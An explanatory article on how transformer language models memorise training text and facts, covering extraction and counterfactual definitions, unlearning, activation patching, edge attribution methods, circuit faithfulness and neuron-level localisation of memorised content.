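# Where transformer language models store memorised information, and why some of it resists removal

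## What does it mean for a transformer to memorise something?

A language model is a neural network, nearly always of a type called a transformer, that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its parameters (also called weights) until its predictions fit that writing well. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar and common associations, but it also learns some passages so exactly that, given the opening words, it continues them word for word. Researchers call this memorisation. It raises privacy and copyright problems, since training text can include phone numbers and whole novels, so researchers have tried to delete particular items from trained models. This works for some items and fails for others, which may be due to where the model stores each item and how it retrieves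 it. Most of the evidence on storage and retrieval comes from open models of 125 million to about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### One prompt through a transformer

Suppose the training text contained the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789" and the prompt is "My phone number is", an example from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For simplicity, assume each word here is one token. An embedding table converts each token into a vector, which starts the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. It does no processing itself, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication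 channel between layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The stream then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. At position *i*, a head adds the following vector to the stream:

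$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, $A_{ij}$ is the weight the head places on position *j*, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head reads and writes. In the example, a head might bring information from "phone" to the last position, "is". The MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and adds its result to the stream.

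After the last block, the stream at "is" equals the original embedding plus everything that the heads and MLP layers have added. A final matrix converts this sum into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the program takes the token with the highest logit, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. If this produces "555" and then the rest of the number, the model has recited the sentence.

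Because the stream is a sum, components at any layer can affect the result directly. Even the embedding has some influence without the layers. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" following "Barack", which the direct path from embedding to logits can supply. Their analysis covers toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, which they had found much harder to interpret. This is a serious gap for studying memorisation because later work places much of a model's factual knowledge in the MLP layers.

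A model's output logits also differ between recitation and ordinary prediction. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) measured the gap between the two highest logits in the open model Pythia-2.8B. The gap averaged 8.79 on memorised text and 2.01 on other text. Because softmax is exponential, a gap of 2.01 makes the top token about 7 times as probable as the runner-up, and a gap of 8.79 makes it about 6,600 times as probable.

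### Memorisation as extraction

Under the usual definition, a string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a *k*-token string *p* immediately followed by *s*, and the model outputs exactly *s* under greedy decoding when given *p*. In the phone-number example, *k* is 4 and *s* is "555-6789". A memorised sequence is a training passage that passes this test. Experiments use longer passages. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro give the model 16, 32 or 50 tokens and require it to reproduce the same number of following tokens.

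It is easy to test whether a model will reproduce memorised text, but the result depends on the prompt. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi. Given "pi is 3.14159", it produces 799 digits, according to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). The weights were the same in both cases, so the model had memorised digits that the shorter prompt did not extract. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal essay on copyright, likewise treats memorisation as a property of the model and extraction as an event that depends on the prompt.

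Greedy decoding can also miss memorised text. It picks the most probable token at each step, so a wrong token that is only slightly more probable than the right one can divert the output from an otherwise well-memorised passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the example of a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B fails to complete greedily but can produce through sampling. An alternative is to compute the probability of the whole continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This product shrinks quickly with length. Fifty tokens at 90% each give about 0.5%, so even a probability of one in a thousand is very high for an exact 50-token match.

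A model can also produce training text that it has not memorised. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model may answer "What is 2^100?" correctly by doing the arithmetic, even if the question and answer are in its training data. Short stretches of ordinary prose can be predictable too. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Given 50 tokens of context, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, which they set from the unseen passages, was 1.84%, about a quarter of that. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. An exact match of 50 tokens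 is therefore good evidence of memorisation, but a match of 10 is not.

### Memorisation as a counterfactual

A different definition asks whether the output would change if the text had been missing from training. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a document *x* as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[M \mid x \text{ in training}] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid x \text{ not in training}]$$

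where *M* is the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicts correctly. To estimate it, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters on each of three datasets, giving every model a random quarter of the documents. They then compared the models that had trained on *x* with those that had not.

The two definitions give different results for templated text. One news dataset contained automatically written notices about stock options, identical except for the company, dates and prices. A model trained on many of these notices could complete the fixed wording of another one exactly, so that wording would pass an extraction test. But two of the notices scored only about 0.036 on the counterfactual measure, because leaving one out of training hardly affects the model's predictions when near-copies remain. A news item in capital letters, which had no near-copies, scored 0.65.

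Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found the same disagreement on a larger scale in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, deleted the training sequences that a model could complete exactly, and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. Some of these had near-duplicates left in the training data, and others were simple patterns, such as counting. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Cooper and colleagues (2026) object that text with surviving near-duplicates should not count as unseen. On that view, the model memorised most of the 40% from near-duplicates, which seems the better reading given the drop to 1%.

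The counterfactual definition is better for identifying which document is responsible for an output. But it requires training hundreds of models, so experiments on the internals of larger models generally use the extraction definition.

### Verbatim text and facts

Both definitions above concern wording, but a model can also retain a text's content without its wording. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset of invented facts, separates verbatim memorisation, where the model can reconstruct the training text exactly, from factual memorisation, where the content matches but the wording is completely different. Models very often learned facts from documents they could not reproduce verbatim.

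Fact recall means producing a specific piece of information, such as a birthplace, in any wording and without the source text in the prompt. A model that supplies the phone number only after "My phone number is" is reciting it, while one that also answers "What number do I call to reach her?" is recalling a fact. The difference affects where to look for the memorised information. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) argues that a memorised paragraph, unlike a single fact, cannot be reduced to one encoding at one point in the model. Reciting a paragraph requires dozens of correct predictions in a row, each with a new context, and different components may matter at different steps.

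### How much do models memorise?

How much a model memorises varies widely from text to text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 sequences. But for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 91% of the text was in 50-token passages that this model would produce at least one time in a hundred, compared with 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey.

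The same researchers then gave the model only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it extend its own output 50 tokens at a time. Their program used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations instead of one, and inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model would have ended the text. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of the model memorises much less.

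Extraction also misses much of what a model has memorised. In the 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have trained on. Measured against the newer book, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* showed evidence of memorisation, but only 12.3% would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. The rest of that 68.5% had a measurable effect on the model's probabilities, but one too small for anyone to recover the text by ordinary sampling.

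Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise. They trained small GPT-style models on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement over chance must be memorisation. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while Morris and colleagues put the training text of one recent model of that size at roughly 7 terabytes. This is a long extrapolation, since the models in their table of capacities have fewer than 7 million parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to another family of small transformers and obtained 0.78 bits per parameter, so the constant is not universal. At either rate, though, a model could keep only a tiny part of its training data word for word.

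### Unlearning, and three meanings of "where"

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, called the forget set. The retain set contains examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Without it, a method could appear to succeed by ruining the model. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) adds that unlearning should also hold for paraphrased requests and be more efficient than retraining without the unwanted data. Forgetting and retaining can conflict when storage is entangled, meaning that memorised content occupies weights that general abilities also use. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that, with the data and algorithms held fixed, less entangled models gave better trade-offs between forgetting and retaining under three unlearning algorithms.

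Finding where information is in a model does not necessarily make it easy to unlearn, because "where" can refer to storage (which weights hold the information), use (which components bring it to the output on a given prompt) or removal (where a change to the weights would make it disappear). Circuit analysis, which looks for a small set of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour, mainly addresses use.

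Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro switched off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2-XL, choosing heads that the model did not need for predicting Wikipedia text. The number of memorised sequences it could recite when given 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473, while its predictions on Wikipedia text improved slightly. Switching off a different set of heads, chosen using another benchmark, also cut recitation sharply. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads. The heads clearly take part in recitation, but the experiment did not test whether they only help to retrieve text that the MLP layers store.

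*LACUNA* shows that an unlearning method can suppress memorised answers without targeting the weights that store them. Boglioni and colleagues trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They let the data on each group of people alter only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the details were stored. They then applied existing unlearning methods and scored how well the weight changes picked out the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO suppressed the answers best but scored only 0.515. A simple method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915, and its deletions held up better when the researchers trained the model further. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, the two methods' deletions held up equally well. Ordinary training also does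 not confine data to chosen weights, so the information that real models memorise may not have such a well-defined location to target.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) cautions that editing the components with the greatest effect on the output may leave a fact in the residual stream, where a different prompt could still reach it. It proposes instead editing the earlier MLP layers in which the model looks the fact up.

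Whether an item has gone therefore depends on how hard one looks. Persistence is the extent to which information survives an attempt to remove it, and researchers test for it in several ways:

- They repeat the original prompt and measure how much of the old answer returns, or how probable it remains.
- They rephrase the request, to find out whether the change affected only one wording.
- They vary or lengthen the context, which can bring out text that a shorter prompt misses.
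- They sample many answers, since greedy decoding shows only one.
- They train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the information from the model's internal activations.
- They train the model a little further, often on related material that does not contain the deleted items, and check whether those items come back.

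## How do researchers trace the circuit behind a memorised output?

Circuit analysis treats the model as a graph whose nodes are usually the attention heads, MLP layers, input embeddings and output logits. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, the input to any node is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes. Each term in that sum is an edge, which connects an earlier node to a later one. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model often used in circuit studies, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, but 32,491 edges. This count treats each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them.

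A circuit is a small subgraph that connects the inputs to the logits and reproduces a given behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines it as the smallest such subgraph, but studies seldom show that no smaller one exists. For the memorised phone number, the circuit for the first token would be the components and connections that lead from "My phone number is" to "555".

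### Activation patching

The basic tool for finding a circuit is activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value from another input, to see whether the output changes. It needs a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which is similar but produces something else. Suppose the clean prompt is "My phone number is" and the corrupted prompt is "My house number is", which the model continues with "12". Under the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher would:

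1. run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every component;
2. run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite the output of one component with the saved value, and let all later components compute from the altered stream;
3. measure how far the result has moved from "555" towards "12", for example by the difference between their logits;
4. undo the change and repeat with the next component.

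In noising, researchers insert a component's value from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the model stops producing "555", that component's clean value was necessary for the behaviour. In denoising, they insert values from the clean run into the corrupted run, one component at a time. If "555" comes back, that component's clean value was sufficient to restore it.

Noising and denoising can identify different components. If component C needs input from both A and B to produce the answer, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B is still corrupted, so denoising can miss components that work only in combination. If either A or B is enough by itself, denoising either one restores the answer. Noising A has no effect in this case because B still supplies the answer, so noising can miss components that duplicate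 each other.

Duplication does occur in real models. Some attention heads have little effect until researchers disable another head, and then compensate for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which such backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled component appeared less than a third as important as it was. A noising experiment on memorised text could therefore miss a second pathway that would still produce the passage after researchers deleted the first.

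When denoising a late component restores a recitation, the information may still have come from earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe, for example, an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's value from the clean run brings "Prize" back, because that value already reflects what the head did. Denoising is therefore a poor guide to where information is stored unless other evidence supports it.

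The results in both directions also depend on which prompts are paired, since patching detects only components that respond to the difference between them. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", patching with values from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while patching with values from an Italian translation finds components that handle the language. Neither finds the components that recognise a statement about a location, because all three prompts are statements of that kind.

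Memorised passages have no obvious counterpart to swap in. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) made prompt pairs by finding the point where a model's output could either follow the training text or diverge from it. In one pair, both prompts describe a Polish weightlifter. The clean prompt ends the sentence there, as the memorised text does, while the corrupted prompt adds "who", the token the model predicted.

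Patching a whole component changes what every later component receives. To find out whether component A affects the output directly or only through component B, a researcher has to patch single edges, the connections between components, so that only one recipient gets the altered value.

### Estimating the effect of every edge

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small would take 32,491 forward passes for each pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation that finds gradients during training. Its score for the edge from node *u* to node *v* is

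$$\text{EAP}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of a loss *L* with respect to the input of *v*, computed on the clean prompt *s*. The loss can be the negative of the logit difference between "555" and "12". The formula multiplies the change in *u*'s output by the slope at the clean input, which assumes that the slope stays constant between the clean and corrupted values.

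EAP can miss a component whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a component with activation *a* has an effect of min(*a*, 1) on the output, so the effect rises with *a* up to 1 and then stays flat. If the activation is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the patched one, the effect falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. But the gradient at *a* = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates the change as (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, and the component appears irrelevant.

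Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient along a path between the two inputs:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

In this formula, *z* and *z′* are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and *m* is the number of steps. As *a* goes from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. The estimate is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which is correct.

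That result assumes infinitely many steps. Hanna and colleagues use five, which in this example would sample the gradient at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first of these lies on the slope, so the estimate would be −0.6. The path is also a straight line through the input embeddings, and activations deeper in the model may not follow one. EAP-IG is therefore still an approximation, but it can detect effects that EAP misses altogether.

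Averaging gradients also allows a wider choice of loss. Many researchers compare the outputs of the patched and unpatched models using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Before any patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and so is every EAP score. EAP-IG avoids this because it takes gradients on blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. Both methods still need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, and such a prompt is hard to find for memorised text.

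### How good are the estimates?

Estimating an effect from a single slope can exaggerate it as well as hide it. Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. They found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27), and EAP overestimated effects by a factor of about two. Yet on two of their three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC, an automated method that patches edges one at a time, at recovering circuits that people had previously worked out by hand. A method can evidently separate important edges from unimportant ones without estimating their effects accurately.

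EAP-IG seems to outperform EAP because it ranks the few most important edges better. Hanna and colleagues tested it on six simple tasks with GPT-2 small. Its numerical errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, but its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well on every task. The gap was largest on tasks such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", where nothing was left of EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits after the researchers removed the disconnected parts. But on a task that involves identifying which of two people receives a gift, neither method's circuits exceeded about 60% of the model's performance when scored by logit difference, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 80%.

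Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. If patching changes an activation by δ, the largest term that the gradient estimate omits is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. It describes how the slope itself changes as the activation moves. Earlier corrections used only the curvature of the component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between that and the curvature of the network as a whole, which was 2 to 66 times larger.

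They compute the missing term, which takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. To flag scores that are likely to be wrong, they divide the term's size by that of the original estimate. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. A single correction would not help with min(*a*, 1), because both the slope and the curvature are zero at *a* = 3. With five steps, the estimate would again be −0.6. The safest way to use any of these methods is to narrow down the candidates and then run actual patching on those that remain.

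### Faithfulness

Once the edges have scores, researchers choose a set of them and test whether it works as a circuit. They run the model on the clean prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that survives. If *b* is the full model's score on the clean prompt, *b′* its score on the corrupted prompt and *m* the circuit's score, then

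$$\text{normalised faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Suppose the score is the logit of "555" minus the logit of "12". The full model scores 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and the circuit scores 6.5. The circuit's faithfulness is (6.5 + 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.85, the level that Hanna et al. and Lasy et al. both require. A circuit that scored 10 would have a faithfulness of 1.2. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that lower the score.

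High faithfulness shows that a circuit is sufficient when values everywhere else are corrupted, but the model may not need the circuit, since a backup pathway outside it might produce the same output. Completeness tests necessity by disabling the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. In the version used in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Completeness is arguably more useful for unlearning, because a passage that survives the loss of its circuit must have another route to the output.

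Two behaviours that share components may still use different mechanisms. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a capital city's country with one for naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. The overlap between their nodes was 0.58, where 1 means identical. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories.

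### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

Researchers test a circuit by disabling, or ablating, every component outside it. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts. Counterfactual ablation, also known as resample ablation, replaces it with the component's output on a corrupted prompt, as in activation patching.

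The choice of replacement value can determine whether a component appears to matter. If a component with activation *a* has effect min(*a*, 1), and its activation is 3 on the current prompt but 2 on average, mean ablation leaves the effect unchanged at 1, while zero ablation removes it entirely. Zeros may also be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so zero ablation can break a model even when the component is unimportant. Mean and counterfactual ablation keep activations closer to their usual range and remove only information that varies between the prompts.

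Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then re-tested a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original study had reported a faithfulness of 87%, but other reasonable methods could put the figure above 100% or below zero. It was higher when they ablated edges instead of whole nodes, and lower when they ablated every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification.

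Even the order of averaging affected measured faithfulness. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 10 and 1, and the circuit's are 8 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 91%, but averaging the two percentages, 80% and 200%, gives 140%. Faithfulness also varied greatly between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. An average close to 100% can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit fails. This is a particular problem for memorisation, because each passage may have its own pathway.

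Miller and colleagues tested whether different ablations can lead to different circuits, using a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled instead of trained, so that its algorithm is known exactly. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head depends on the position of each token, which it receives through an edge from the input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. The edge is not in the circuit under counterfactual ablation, because token positions are the same in every prompt and the replacement value carries the same information. An earlier study had tested three automated methods that use counterfactual ablation, but it compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit, and all three appeared to make mistakes. They made no mistakes when compared with the counterfactual-ablation circuit.

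A set of prompts has no single correct circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation. If the clean and corrupted prompts are both short biographies, a counterfactual circuit will leave out the components the model uses to recognise and continue biographies in general, whereas zero ablation would tend to include them. When two studies identify different components as responsible for a memorised passage, the first thing to check is whether they used the same ablation.

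### Tests against a known answer

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit reproduces an output, but it cannot confirm that a method has found the weights that store the information. To confirm that, researchers need a model in which they already know which weights store it. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) introduces a test using such a model, along with a second test on naturally memorised text.

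In the injection test, researchers took 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose a random 1% or 0.1% of the MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then checked how many of the chosen neurons each localisation method could find. In the deletion test, they used passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training, 505 for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. They switched off the neurons that a method selected for one passage and measured how much the model forgot of that passage and of the others.

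Researchers have compared five methods for finding the neurons behind a memorised passage. Zero-Out switches off neurons one at a time. Activations ranks neurons by how strongly they fire and how much they add to the layer's output. Integrated gradients averages gradients as a neuron's activation rises from zero. Slimming and Hard Concrete, adapted from techniques for shrinking models, learn a mask over all the neurons at once, keeping as few as possible while the model still reproduces the passage. Hard Concrete pushes each mask value towards either 0 or 1, whereas Slimming often leaves values in between.

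The table gives results for the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, on which Chang and colleagues did not run Zero-Out. The second column shows the share of injected neurons that each method found when the researchers injected 1% of neurons and the method selected 1%. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when the researchers switched off 0.5% of neurons.

| Method | Injected neurons found | Loss on the target passage | Loss on other memorised passages |
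|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 36.8% | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 39.9% | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8% | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 7.9% | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Every method did far better than chance, and the two tests ranked the methods similarly across all the models. The mask-learning methods erased the most but also did the most damage to other passages. Integrated gradients was more selective, removing over six points from the target for each point lost elsewhere, compared with about four for Hard Concrete. Zero-Out searches exhaustively but was not the best method on the smaller models, which suggests that the effect of removing many neurons together is hard to predict from removing them one at a time. EAP and EAP-IG may have the same weakness because they score each edge individually.

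When switching off the neurons for one memorised passage damaged recall of others, those others were often related to it. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one postal address harmed recall of other addresses, and similar confusion occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods may have picked out the neurons imprecisely, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could separate them. The deletion test cannot show which explanation is right.

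These results date from 2023 and 2024 and cover only the MLP layers, not attention heads or the edge-based methods above. The injection test is also artificial. The model may not have used all of the neurons that Chang and colleagues altered, although recall was higher when they altered fewer. Boglioni and colleagues add that this injection did not mix the new sentences with general language training. Their LACUNA models hold invented personal details in known weights. LACUNA mixes these details with general language training and tracks individual weights instead of whole neurons.

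Boglioni and colleagues also explain that such models are needed because checking one localisation method against another would show only whether the two agree. AlphaEdit, one of the unlearning methods they compared, edits MLP layers that earlier patching research had identified as important for facts, but its changes did not single out the right weights even within those layers. This is limited evidence against patching, because the researchers had scattered the storage at random across nearly the whole model, and ordinary training might not do that. Other research does not use prompt pairs and instead looks for memorisation in the weights themselves, using the curvature of the loss.

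### Attribution graphs and circuits of neurons

One MLP layer can contain thousands of neurons with unrelated roles, so recent methods trace circuits through units smaller than whole layers or attention heads. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published attribution graphs. They first trained a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, which rebuilds the layers' outputs from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, the researchers held the attention patterns fixed, which made each feature's direct effect on later features and on the output linear. The graph shows the strongest of these effects.

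An attribution graph measures influence within a substitute model on a single prompt. In one case study, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and the graph contained features for the state. The substitute does not reproduce the original model exactly, and the differences appear in the graph as uninterpreted error terms. If a memorised passage depends on rare details that the features capture poorly, much of its pathway might end up in these error terms.

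Arora and colleagues trace circuits through the model's own MLP neurons instead of the substitute. Their circuits were about 100 times smaller when they used the neurons' activations rather than the output of the MLP layer, which mixes the neurons together. They attribute part of the common assumption that neuron circuits would be unmanageably large to measuring that output.

They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten that their version of integrated gradients needed. RelP treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant. A similar treatment of min(*a*, 1) at *a* = 3 would write it as *a* × 1/3 and hold the 1/3 fixed. This would correctly estimate a change of −1 for a patch to 0, but it would estimate −0.5 for a patch to 1.5, where the true change is zero. RelP's estimates can therefore also be wrong for individual components.

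Arora and colleagues' main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the selected neurons and set the others to their mean values. A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position, came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness. The count of 200 excludes attention heads. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, they repeated Anthropic's case study of cities, states and capitals, and found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step. Altering these groups changed the model's answer.

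Neither the agreement task nor the capitals task involves reciting a passage, and it is unknown whether a memorised paragraph would have such a compact circuit. Neuron-level tracing does have a practical advantage for studying recitation, because it could trace a memorised passage without an invented counterpart. When Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test, they selected neurons without paired prompts, measuring each one against an activation of zero, and their main findings held.

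## How is a single fact stored and retrieved?

A fact is easier to trace than a passage because the answer to a question such as which country the Colosseum is in is often a single token. According to the leading account, developed between 2020 and 2023, MLP layers store the fact and attention heads move it to the position where the model uses it. This account has held up fairly well in outline, but researchers still disagree about whether a fact is stored in a particular layer and whether the neurons involved can be interpreted individually.

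### MLP neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each MLP neuron works as a small memory. Its input weights form a key, which the layer compares with the residual stream, and its output weights form a value, which the neuron adds to the stream. Leaving out constant bias terms, the layer's output is

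$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here *x* is the stream at one token position, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of neuron *i*, and *f* is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The number $f(x \cdot k_i)$ is the neuron's activation. The better the key matches the stream, the more of its value the neuron adds.

Suppose a layer with only two neurons is processing the token "Colosseum". The first neuron's key matches Roman landmarks, and its value adds 5 to a score for Italy. The second neuron's key matches Parisian landmarks, and its value adds 5 to a score for France. If their activations are 1 and 0.2, the layer adds 5 for Italy and 1 for France. The answer depends on both neurons and on how the residual stream represents the building, and neither neuron contains the sentence "The Colosseum is in Italy".

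Geva and colleagues tested this idea on a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons and, for each, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". Higher layers had more patterns based on meaning, such as descriptions of television shows.

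The evidence on values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of tokens and checked whether the top token matched the one that followed the neuron's strongest training example. The match rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and then rose to 3.5%, compared with the 0.0004% expected by chance. Lower layers may write information in a form that the output matrix cannot decode directly.

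Single neurons also seldom determined a layer's prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was often a common word such as "the". These tests covered next-word prediction in general, not facts specifically, but they give little reason to expect each fact to be stored in a single neuron.

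### From the subject to the answer

Geva and three other researchers later proposed how a model gets from a subject to its attribute, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations* (2023), which Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a set of course notes, includes among its main readings. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", the steps would be:

1. Early attention heads gather the pieces of the name at its last token. Early and middle MLP layers then enrich that position with attributes of the Colosseum, such as "Italy", "Rome" and "ancient".
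2. Attention heads bring information about the relation, "country of", to the final position.
3. Later attention heads read the enriched position and carry "Italy" to the final position, where it raises the logit for that token.

The enrichment happens at the last token of the name because a transformer of this kind can use only the current and earlier tokens at each position. If the tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into several tokens, the model cannot identify the building from the first one. The MLP layers at the last token of the name cannot respond to "country of", which comes later, so they add attributes before the question is available, and later attention heads select among them.

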